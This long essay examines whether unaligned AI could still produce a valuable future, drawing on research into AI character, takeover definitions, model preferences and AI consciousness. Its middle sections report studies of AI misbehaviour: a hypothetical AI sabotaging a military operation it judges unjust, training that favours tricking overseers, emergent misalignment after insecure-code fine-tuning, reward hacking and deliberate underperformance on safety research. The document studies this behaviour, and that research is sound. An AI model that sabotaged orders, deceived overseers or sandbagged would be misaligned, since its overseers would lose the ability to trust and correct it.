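Besides alignment, people could choose what sort of character to give an AI. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it's far from obvious that AIs should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

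MacAskill wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) likewise recommends work on giving AIs good values as well as keeping them corrigible and under control. Developers would still need the technical part of alignment, because they can't reliably give an AI good values unless they can give it the aims they intend.

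In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) compare "obedient" AIs, which nearly always follow instructions, with "ethical" ones, which also act on their own sense of what is right. Suppose an AI that handles deliveries for a large company notices that someone is ordering the parts for a biological weapon. It tells the authorities if its developers trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if they trained it only to do its job. Or suppose a general asks an AI to build a regiment of machines loyal only to him. An AI that obeys the law itself might still agree if nobody had forbidden it to create machines that break the law.

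MacAskill and Davidson also give an example in which good values backfire. An army uses an AI with an admirable character, and the AI decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the AI's makers of building a dangerous political weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's AI that simply follows orders. They suggest that the first AI would have done better with clear rules, agreed in advance by both parties, about when it would help the military.

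Their main worry about their own argument is that companies may have little choice in how their AIs behave. Customers want helpful AIs, armies want AIs that don't refuse orders, and determined users can often get an AI to do things it was trained to refuse. It's also much easier to train an AI to write poems that people like than to promote the flourishing of all conscious beings, because people can quickly tell whether they like a poem.

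MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures still leave companies a good deal of choice over their AIs' character. Today's leading AIs already differ in character, and a company far ahead of its rivals could choose more freely. Constitutional crises are rare, so an AI's behavior in one has almost no effect on sales, but it could matter enormously. People also don't yet have firm expectations of AI, and the kind they get used to may determine whether they are shocked by an AI without principles or resent one that refuses requests.

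They expect the character of AIs to have most of its effect before superintelligence arrives, for example by making coups less likely and improving the advice that leaders get. A total utilitarian should therefore care about AI character mainly if those effects last. Training an AI in good values could also help even if it failed to keep the AI under human control, because those values might survive. If there is a 20% chance of a takeover, and the training raises the value of the future after one from nothing to 2%, the expected gain is 0.004, a fifth of what preventing the takeover would be worth on MacAskill's figures.

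In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs, from one like a hammer, which its owner can use to hit someone over the head, to one with entirely its own goals, which helps people only when it feels like it. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, MacAskill prefers a middle course, in which AIs have helpful social instincts but don't promote a particular moral view. This is politically sensible, but a strict utilitarian may find it too modest, because an AI with good social instincts wouldn't necessarily want to fill the galaxies with happy minds. An AI that did want to would be promoting a moral view most people reject, and would invite the sort of backlash that MacAskill and Davidson describe.

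Bentham's Bulldog would eventually go much further and let AIs make most of the important decisions. These AIs would think hard about morality and change their values when they found good arguments, instead of preserving the moral opinions of the twenty-first century. People would hand over power only after they had strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming against them and the AIs had shown good judgement in smaller matters, such as running a company. Humans might keep the solar system, which contains only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

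The plan depends on people being able to tell good moral reasoning from bad. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could probably judge how well an AI argues, but they disagree about most of the questions it would have to answer, so they couldn't easily check its conclusions. Still, the same problem arises with human decision-makers, who seldom have to show any skill at philosophy before they take office.

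### Keeping good futures within reach

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, building any detailed picture of it into AIs may be a mistake. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for a good intermediate state instead. MacAskill calls this state "viatopia", meaning a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this approach to that of a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help, and to that of lost hikers who climb to higher ground before they decide where to go.

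MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have often tried, with results that horrified their descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that approach would give too little guidance if superintelligence brought many huge problems at once, because people would still have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that they could become wiser first.

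His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. People would also need the time and motivation to think about their values, and institutions in which better arguments tend to win. Such a society wouldn't have to answer every moral question correctly right away, because better institutions could prevent many related mistakes at once.

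*How to Make the Future Better* suggests that governments could make it harder for anyone to use AI to stage a coup, and could agree not to claim other star systems until they have settled how to share them. They could also put expiry dates on major new laws. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and the satellite network Intelsat began under a temporary agreement, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

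Some of these steps could do harm. A treaty about space written today might be worse than one that wiser people would write later, and it might be hard to undo. Slowing down AI, another of MacAskill's suggestions, would delay any cures it might bring to people alive now. MacAskill expects that many of his ideas are misguided. A viatopia only makes a near-best future easier to reach, and its citizens could still consider all the possibilities and choose a small, comfortable world.

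### Good successors

People could also look for unaligned AIs that would do well in charge. Under a test Christiano proposed in 2018, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as aligned AI. This standard is high compared with aligned AI, but it may not be high compared with the best feasible future. If people with aligned AI would achieve only 10% of what is possible, an AI that achieved just over 9% would meet it.

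Christiano warns against assuming that any clever AI would be a good successor to humanity. People who think of AIs as humanity's children imagine them spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art. He thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some strange form of profit. He also separates whether an AI deserves kindness from whether it should be in charge. We might owe a conscious AI good treatment without having any reason to give it control of the galaxies. Companies could also build AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

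Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, partly because of the golden rule. If aliens had reached our position first, we would want them to consider our interests even if we could do nothing for them in return. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position to those aliens. People can prevent it from existing, but doing so might mean seriously risking extinction or building an AI that nobody would be happy with. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI were a random draw from the same range of civilisations as humanity. Real AIs almost certainly differ from us in other ways, which makes him much less sure.

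He illustrates the idea with a thought experiment he admits is "completely insane". In it, people simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap planets, which seems much better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction.

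Selfish civilisations would undermine the scheme by keeping their own planet and accepting another. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and handing over control only if they would do the same for others. He adds that we can't be sure we aren't simulated people taking such a test, and that this uncertainty would give even selfish people a reason to be kind. One commenter thought predicting an alien society's behaviour might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution would also have the resources to test the aliens in a great many situations.

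The thought experiment weakens the claim that every unaligned AI would be a bad successor, though it doesn't offer a practical way to build AI. If a simulated civilisation could be a good successor, other AIs might be too, and Christiano considers it important to find out which. An AI trained on human writing has a different history from an evolved civilisation, so it wouldn't necessarily be a good successor even if the simulated civilisation were.

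Christiano regards building a good successor as a Plan B. Even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, he would strongly prefer aligned AI, because it would give them longer to think before making an irreversible choice. Plan B becomes more attractive as alignment looks harder. If an attempt at alignment had a 50% chance of success and otherwise ended in extinction, an AI worth 60% as much as aligned AI would be the better choice, even though it would fail Christiano's test.

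## What unaligned AIs would want

Whether an unaligned AI could be a good successor depends on what it would want. People disagree about this partly because they have different AIs in mind.

### Which AI counts as unaligned?

Barnett uses "unaligned AI" to mean the AI that companies would build by default, with the ordinary commercial training that Shah already counts as alignment work. He expects that training to continue even if every alignment researcher quit, because a docile AI that fits into human society is worth more money than an alien one.

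His comparison of such an AI to an employee creates a problem for his argument. Employees who want slightly different things than their employer does usually leave the employer in charge. If unaligned AIs were equally docile, people would still decide what to do with the stars, so alignment would make little difference. What unaligned AIs want matters to the long-run future mainly if they come to control a large share of its resources, either by taking them by force or because people gradually hand those resources over.

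The word "takeover" can mean different things. Barnett asked whether we would say that Europe took over the world in the age of imperialism, or that smart people are in control of it today. He thinks an AI takeover is more or less inevitable and not bad in itself on some definitions, but bad and not particularly likely on others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the question with him, uses the word only for illegal or unauthorised seizures of power, and put the chance of one at perhaps 25%.

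Greenblatt expects AIs that seize power to be worse than the average AI. He argues that a successful takeover is strong evidence that the AI's makers failed to give it the values they wanted. Barnett doesn't think it is strong evidence.

The definition of "unaligned" can matter more than any disagreement about the facts. Suppose that 60% of the AIs companies build by default have roughly human values, and that a future run by one of them is worth 80% as much as a future run by aligned AI. The other 40% have goals that are worth nothing. If 5% of the first group and 45% of the second seize power, only one in seven of the AIs that seize power has roughly human values. Suppose also that just 10% of AIs have roughly human values in cases where ordinary training fails as well, which are closer to what Shah calls unaligned.

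| What "unaligned AI" means | Share with human-like values | Average value of a future it runs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI companies build by default (Barnett) | 60% | 0.48 |
| An AI that has seized power (Greenblatt) | 14% | 0.11 |
| An AI that even ordinary training failed to align (Shah) | 10% | 0.08 |

All three could accept every number in the table, though the middle row depends on AIs with bad goals being more likely to seize power. If both groups were equally likely to do so, the middle row would match the top row. Davidson points out that takeovers may have more to do with disobedience than with bad goals, which would bring the two rows closer together.

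Greenblatt's definition is the right one for deciding whether to pay for more alignment research, if the research helps by preventing takeovers and people then do as well as they would with aligned AI. In that case, each takeover prevented gains 0.89 rather than 0.52. Barnett's definition can seem to fit because the decision depends on what AIs would be like without the research.

### Where an AI's goals might come from

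Many people who fear unaligned AI expect its goals to be more or less arbitrary. A commenter on Barnett's essay traced this expectation to Yudkowsky's account of intelligence as skill in reaching goals. On that account, joy, curiosity and friendship are among the things people use intelligence to get, rather than parts of intelligence itself, so an AI could be far more intelligent than people and have none of them. The commenter added that people who think this way wouldn't call the result an AI "civilisation".

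Training could produce such an AI because it tests the AI's behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If developers train an AI to escape from mazes in which the exit is always a green door, the AI might learn to look for exits or to look for green doors, and it would get full marks either way. The difference would appear only in a different kind of maze, such as one where a green door opens into a cupboard. A more powerful AI could learn a much wider range of unintended goals, most of which would have nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

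However, we can't work out how likely each goal is by counting the possible goals. An AI trained on a large amount of human writing before it is trained on tasks such as solving mazes will learn some goals much more easily than others.

Barnett expects AIs to have human-like values, with errors, because of how they are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. To do this well, the model has to learn what people value and how different kinds of people behave. Developers then train it to act as one character, usually a helpful assistant. Errors can come from the training text, the people who rate the model's answers or the choice of character. Barnett still thinks this training is a much more robust way to get values like ours than the evolution of an alien species, and he finds it highly unlikely that AIs would be stranger to us than real aliens.

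He grants that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences. Shah thinks this quite likely, because a mind that differs from ours will on average have fewer of our traits. Most detailed guesses about an unknown mind are wrong, so he would put the chance that it feels empathy near zero unless there were a particular reason to expect it. That is sensible for a mind we know nothing about, but training an AI to imitate millions of people who do feel empathy is such a reason, although the AI might learn the behaviour without the motive.

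Training by reward could also leave an AI with drives that nobody intended. Developers set the AI a task, a person or program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success, including any cheating the checker missed.

Greenblatt described an AI that reads for the equivalent of 100 million years at one token (a word or part of a word) per second. He estimated that the AIs of the time had read for at most about three million years at that rate. The AI he described reads low-quality web pages and machine-generated data. Its developers then select aggressively for results, which in practice favours versions that trick their overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly. He thought this scenario was somewhat worse than the typical case.

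Barnett answered that evolution, culture and upbringing reward deception too. What people say they would do as dictator of the world often differs from what they would really do. Humans are also ruthless about survival and status, and he didn't see why some kind of ruthlessness should make AIs much worse successors. His reply works against anyone who holds AIs to a higher standard than people. But humans evolved their ruthlessness alongside affection for their children and friends, whereas an AI that spends most of its training on software tasks may face much weaker pressure to care about anyone.

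Christiano's automated PepsiCo, which spreads through space in pursuit of profit, fits this last kind of AI best. A company's employees have ordinary human values, but competition rewards profit, so the company pursues profit regardless of what they care about. Similarly, an AI could contain many human ideas and still act on whatever its training rewarded. Christiano suggested that it might end up pursuing an inscrutable goal that descended from profit but had lost its original purpose. For instance, an AI built to raise sales might keep increasing a number in a database even after all the customers had died.

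Christiano himself said that the comparison wasn't remotely accurate. Real companies need customers and workers, and governments can fine them or close them down. These limits are a large part of why profit-seeking is often useful to other people, and an AI that owned the galaxies would have none of them. But Barnett doesn't think a goal has to be noble for someone to enjoy reaching it. A person's wish for a luxury watch seems no worthier to him than an AI's wish for a paperclip. If he is right, the automated PepsiCo might create some value, but only as a side effect.

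A real AI could have a mix of human-like values, drives learned from reward in training, and some arbitrary quirks. Experiments on current models give some idea of the mix.

### What models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, to correct for any tendency to pick the first option, and then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices.

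The larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak and a kayak to a bicycle, it should prefer a parrot to a bicycle. The largest models broke this rule in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Larger models also had more similar preferences to each other, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train on much of the same text.

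This is evidence that models acquire human-like values rather than arbitrary goals, which should differ from one model to the next. But the models' values had serious errors. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues found no sign of models actively resisting such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

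A detail of the method should interest total utilitarians more than any of these biases. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value a model put on N lives with the formula

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

and the fit was often very good. On this curve, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 is worth no more than going from one to two. To a total utilitarian it is worth a thousand times more. Going from a single life to 10¹⁹ lives would be worth as much as going from 10¹⁹ to the 10³⁸ that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support. An AI that really valued lives like this would lose interest in creating more of them when it had used only a minute part of the available resources.

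The method may partly explain the curve, since the scores depend on how reliably a model picks one option over another. Many people are also insensitive to large numbers, so the result makes models look human rather than alien. But it doesn't support the hope that models are already more utilitarian than we are.

Barnett guessed that GPT-4 was more utilitarian than the average person. Trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several, are often used to test this. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests four OpenAI models on two trolley problems in four wordings, and reports wording effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. It warns that a wording that asks for advice may simply trigger refusals. Even if a model's answers were consistent, we would learn little from them about what it would do with empty galaxies, because a model that would sacrifice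 one person to save five might not want to create five new people.

### Do the preferences hold, and do they matter?

If a model's preferences change with the task, it's hard to say which of them would guide a more powerful AI. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked for some choices directly and made others part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script.

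The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed with the task. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. Human life and self-preservation were among the less stable subjects. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, compared with two regions for the video script and none for the other tasks.

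So current models have stable, human-like views on broad priorities, such as that nuclear war is worse than debt, but unstable views on finer questions. The long-run future may depend on those finer questions. Nearly any AI with human-like values would avoid a nuclear war, but it would also have to decide how much a billion new lives are worth compared with its own survival or a wilderness. None of the settings in the experiment resembles making such a decision and carrying it out.

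Preferences also need to affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

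The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, hardly better than chance. The models could have tried harder, though. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time. The figure was 61% when a model was told that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled".

Harmful causes were the exception. When winning would pay for something harmful, the judges preferred the work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) similarly reported that a model's worse work on some safety research was associated with its ethical doubts. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models' later training best explains the effect. This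 suggests that developers can give an AI motives that affect its work, while preferences that emerge on their own may affect it much less.

This makes it hard to use today's unintended preferences as evidence for or against the neutrality claim. If they hardly motivate a model to write a better essay, we shouldn't infer from them that a future AI would fill space with happy minds or that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. But companies are training AIs to pursue goals over longer periods, and this could make the AIs more likely to act on such preferences.

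Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made choices more realistic by requiring 20 models to begin the task they had picked. They use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. The models chose between a set of tasks and a set of the same type that was twice as long. They were more likely to choose the shorter set when the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when they were creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

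The models could also choose which of two questions to answer. Their favourites were nearly always questions that led to the kind of thing they wrote when left to themselves. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A typical model would choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. In a separate test with professional work, models liked scientific and technical jobs and disliked real estate.

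Some of these tastes seem to come from how models are rewarded in training. People tend to give low ratings to answers they don't want to hear, so training may teach a model to avoid giving them. But Wang and colleagues point out that companies often reward models for doing tedious work, and that nothing obvious in training explains a dislike of real estate. Such tastes might come from human writing, since plenty of people find sorting words dull, or they might be quirks. Purely random quirks are unlikely, because models from different companies shared many of the same tastes, though they agreed less about jobs than about questions.

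Even if an AI strongly prefers one task to another, we may not be able to predict what it would do if it no longer had to choose from a list. Knowing that a person prefers metaphors to spreadsheets, for example, wouldn't help us much in judging whether they would be a kind ruler.

### How training can go wrong all at once

These experiments measured the preferences of models that had been through their usual training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) looked at how a small amount of bad training changes a model. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it.

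The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, give violent advice in reply to harmless questions, and praise Nazi ideas. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the extra training. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

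Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, the insecure code was the same but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, and the effect didn't appear. They infer that the effect depends on the intention the training seems to show. A model trained to act like a programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's work may take on other traits of a bad person too.

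Later work supports this explanation. Researchers found that the bad training strengthened some of the models' internal features, including one they called a "toxic persona", which then became active in conversations unrelated to code. The effect also appeared in a model that had been trained to predict text but never to act as an assistant.

An AI with arbitrary goals would have no reason to praise Nazis. The villain the model plays comes from human writing, so the experiment is evidence that unaligned AIs would have human-like values rather than arbitrary ones, but it also makes human-like values look much less safe. Barnett's account suggests an AI whose values are slightly off, as an employee's are. Betley and colleagues produced something closer to Tomasik's flipped-sign case, in which a model has learned very well what people value and acts against it.

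The experiment also suggests that a model rewarded for cheating might become the sort of character who cheats, rather than just developing a narrow love of high scores. Betley and colleagues cite work that found the same kind of misalignment after training on reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score. In November 2025, Anthropic published its own study of misalignment arising from reward hacking.

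Bad values can also pass from one model to another without anyone noticing. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code produced lists of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. Barnett's argument relies on AIs learning from human data, so it weakens if companies increasingly train them on the output of other AIs.

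These results support only limited conclusions. Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a model that talks about enslaving humanity isn't working towards it. Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed acceptable. In related work, at least three quarters of the programming examples had to be insecure to cause the effect, and a small amount of harmless training afterwards reduced it considerably. Developers who noticed the problem could probably fix it. An AI that went on to control vast resources would be one whose problem developers had missed or that had become good at hiding it. We can't learn much about such an AI from experiments on a model that openly praises Nazis.

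### What evidence would settle the matter

Taken together, the experiments make arbitrary goals look less likely than they did when Yudkowsky first described them. They don't yet separate human-like values from drives left by reward, because the models that researchers compare have usually learned from similar text and received similar rewards. A better experiment would train many copies of an AI and change one thing at a time. The three accounts of where goals come from predict different results:

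| If AIs mainly have | Copies that differ only by chance would end up | More training by reward would |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary goals | With different goals from each other | Change their goals unpredictably |
| Human-like values with errors | Close to each other and fairly close to people | Change their values little |
| Drives left by reward | Close to each other but further from people | Move them towards whatever it rewarded |

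Researchers would also need to test whether an AI wants to keep improving the welfare of others as its resources grow, which is the wish that matters most to a total utilitarian. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" with a computer and a web connection, limited to ten steps. A longer version could give an AI a real budget and no user to please, and record what share it spent on the welfare of others as the budget grew from a hundred dollars to a million. The share might hold steady or rise, or the AI might help a few people and then lose interest, as the logarithmic curve suggests. Either result would be some evidence about what the AI would do with more.

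A capable AI might guess that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. Reading its preferences from its internal workings would help. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and found that it worked better on larger models. But the tool learned from choices the model had made openly, so it would need to be checked on models trained to hide their preferences.

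No test of a weak AI can prove what a very powerful one would do, but trends could still justify a large change of view. If concern for others survived a thousandfold increase in training by reward, Barnett's default AI would look much more promising. If that concern steadily faded, Greenblatt's worry would look much more plausible. Researchers should also give people the same choices and budgets as the AIs, because the neutrality claim depends on how AIs compare with us.

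## Whether an AI civilisation would have value without aiming at it

An AI that doesn't care about anyone's welfare might still add to total welfare by enjoying its own existence. Christiano distinguishes between an AI that is a moral patient, whose life can go well or badly in a way that matters, and an AI with good preferences, meaning that the world improves when it gets what it wants. An AI could have either property without the other. For example, an AI that felt nothing might fill the galaxies with happy beings, and a conscious AI might enjoy turning planets into paperclips.

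Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences in the long run, because its preferences could determine what happens to billions of galaxies. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two, and that someone who argues for caring about AI welfare will end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. People on both sides of this dispute may eventually want a universe full of valuable AIs, so they needn't disagree about whether a mind has to be biological.

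Christiano doesn't expect much value to arise by luck. If an AI wanted as many objects of some kind as possible, and those objects turned out to be conscious and to enjoy themselves, he would still expect too little good experience to matter, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good. A commenter objected that the future might not belong to AIs with such definite goals. It could contain many artificial creatures with muddled desires, and competition among them might shape events more than any plan. How those creatures felt would then matter more, since no agent's preferences would decide what happened to the stars.

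### Would the AIs feel anything?

Barnett's case for conscious AIs starts with the octopus. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and their nervous systems have almost no structures in common. If both are conscious, consciousness probably arose at least twice, which suggests that it isn't a rare accident.

Shah replied that this makes consciousness look common among evolved minds, not among minds in general. AIs may not need the feelings that help a brain learn, because their training is separate from their thinking. An AI can also learn during a conversation without changing its weights, for example by picking up a rule from a few examples, but Shah found it very unclear what would correspond to pleasure or pain in that kind of learning.

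He doubts that AIs need such feelings, but they might have them anyway. Even a conscious AI, though, might feel no pleasure or pain, and a hedonistic utilitarian would then give its life no value. The octopus example doesn't settle whether AIs would feel either, because octopuses, like humans, have nerve cells and bodies to protect.

Barnett's other argument is that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information. Under Global Workspace Theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They searched for information that the model was ready to put into words, because scientists also test for consciousness in people by whether they can report an experience. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious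 global workspace* (2026), a commentary on their work, the theory also requires a system to report its states to itself, even if it says nothing aloud. Finding information that a model can put into words is therefore only part of the test.

Experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious. In Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, the researcher Lucius Caviola contrasts the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness is unlikely to emerge from computation, with the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks conscious AI is possible in principle and sees a small chance that it already exists. Caviola also warns against trusting what AIs say about themselves, because they learn from human writing and can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any.

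### What the experts think

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that could fare at least roughly as well or badly as a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. For creation by a given date, the medians were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

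Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. But AI researchers in another survey gave similar long-run answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience exists was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

A total utilitarian also needs to know whether these minds would be happy. Caviola and Saad's participants reached no consensus, but leaned slightly towards thinking that digital minds would have good lives overall. Some expected people to design the minds for well-being, or thought the minds could modify themselves to feel better. Others expected developers to neglect the minds' welfare, or feared that training would cause suffering. Participants also disagreed about whether people would create digital minds on purpose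 or as a by-product of other work. Minds created as a by-product could easily have bad lives, since nobody would have planned for them to have good ones.

Newer assessments concentrate on current models. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) goes furthest, arguing that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. Derek Shiller, who made the case for replacing humanity with artificial creatures, has since worked on a more systematic approach. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 views of consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself or consists mainly of carbon compounds. For most indicators, experts estimated how likely each system was to have the property, and other experts rated how plausible each view was.

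The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and on some of the 13 views it favoured consciousness. The evidence counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the exact probabilities.

Caution seems right, because the answer depends so much on the theory of consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, grouped theories by what consciousness depends on in each: behaviour, computation, a system's physical pattern of cause and effect, the organisation of a living body, or the relation between a body and its surroundings. Their calculated probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 under different assumptions,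 and the weight given to each kind of theory affected the result as much as the reading of the evidence did. The range measures how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, so we shouldn't take its midpoint as an estimate.

Chandaria and colleagues find that many of the features that theories associate with consciousness are also ones a generally intelligent system would need. This supports Barnett's view, because more capable AIs may then become stronger candidates for consciousness whether or not anyone intends it. Chandaria and colleagues describe this part of their work as speculative and highly contested. It would also do little to reassure someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body, since an AI could be highly intelligent without one.

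Even if an AI is conscious, we may not know how many minds to count. A company might run one model in a million conversations at once. Chandaria and colleagues cite Chalmers, who asks whether the conscious subject would be the model, the hardware it runs on, or something that lasts for one or more conversations. A total utilitarian's estimate of the value in the same data centre could therefore vary by a factor of a million.

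Most of this uncertainty applies equally to aligned and unaligned AIs. But anyone who set out to create happy minds could choose the kind most likely to be conscious. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to support experience in principle, though they expected other AIs to come first. An agent that wanted only cheap labour would have no reason to pay extra for a brain simulation. Doubt about AI consciousness therefore lowers the expected value of AIs doing ordinary work more than that of deliberate efforts to create happy minds.

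### Work, selfishness and altruism

Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents who are trying to create it. He thinks only a tiny fraction of the available computing power will go towards running the economy, and only part of that will involve anyone whose life matters. He adds that these workers' minds would be built for work rather than for living well. He told Barnett that the most important consideration was the density of value, meaning how much good a given amount of computing power can produce. Someone who uses a computer to design good lives might get vastly more value from it than someone who uses it to design better computers.

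Barnett answered that people consume things to satisfy their preferences, including the preference to be happy, so economic consumption isn't just a side effect. He thought selfish happiness counts equally, and he saw no reason to expect altruists to produce more intense happiness than selfish agents would produce for themselves.

He is right, and his reply shows that an agent can create value deliberately without being altruistic. An AI that redesigns its own mind for bliss is setting out to create something valuable, even if it cares about nobody else. We should compare the share of resources each civilisation would devote to good experiences, whoever has them.

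Greenblatt's best response is that selfish agents have no special reason to create more agents, so they may leave most of the universe's capacity for good lives unused. On Bostrom's figures, ten billion people could run their minds on about 10²⁷ computer operations per second, while a single star could supply 10⁴², so they would need only a thousand-trillionth of one star's output. If each person made their mind a billion times larger in pursuit of pleasure, they would together still need only a millionth of it. Selfish happiness among the original humans can therefore be only a tiny part of what is possible, unless they want to keep enlarging their minds without limit.

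Barnett pointed out that a much larger population of poorer AIs could be better, by total utilitarian standards, than a small human population that alignment might make rich. Greenblatt thought the value of either population would be negligible compared with what deliberate effort could produce. He also wasn't convinced that the AI population would be larger, and he suspected that current training gives AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. Such an AI might want a program to work without wanting to enjoy fixing it.

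Their disagreement is narrower than it appears. Barnett's argument depends on there being many AIs that seek their own happiness and are good at achieving it.

### How much density matters

A small model compares ordinary activity with deliberate effort. Let each unit of resources in ordinary use produce 1 unit of value, and let each unit that someone devotes to creating good lives produce k units. If a civilisation devotes a share s of its resources to creating good lives, its total value per unit of resources is

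(1 − s) + s × k.

Suppose, for illustration only, that humans would devote 1% of their activity to deliberately creating value and AIs would devote 0.1%. If deliberate effort is 1,000 times as productive as ordinary activity, the human civilisation scores 0.99 + 10, or about 11, and the AI civilisation scores 0.999 + 1, or about 2. If deliberate effort is only 10 times as productive, the scores are nearly equal, at about 1.09 and 1.01.

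The result also depends on the value of ordinary activity, which could be zero if the workers feel nothing and negative if they suffer.

| Value of ordinary activity, per unit | Value of deliberate effort, per unit | Humans devote 1% | AIs devote 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.99 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 1,000 | 9.01 | 0.001 |
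| −1 | 10 | −0.89 | −0.99 |

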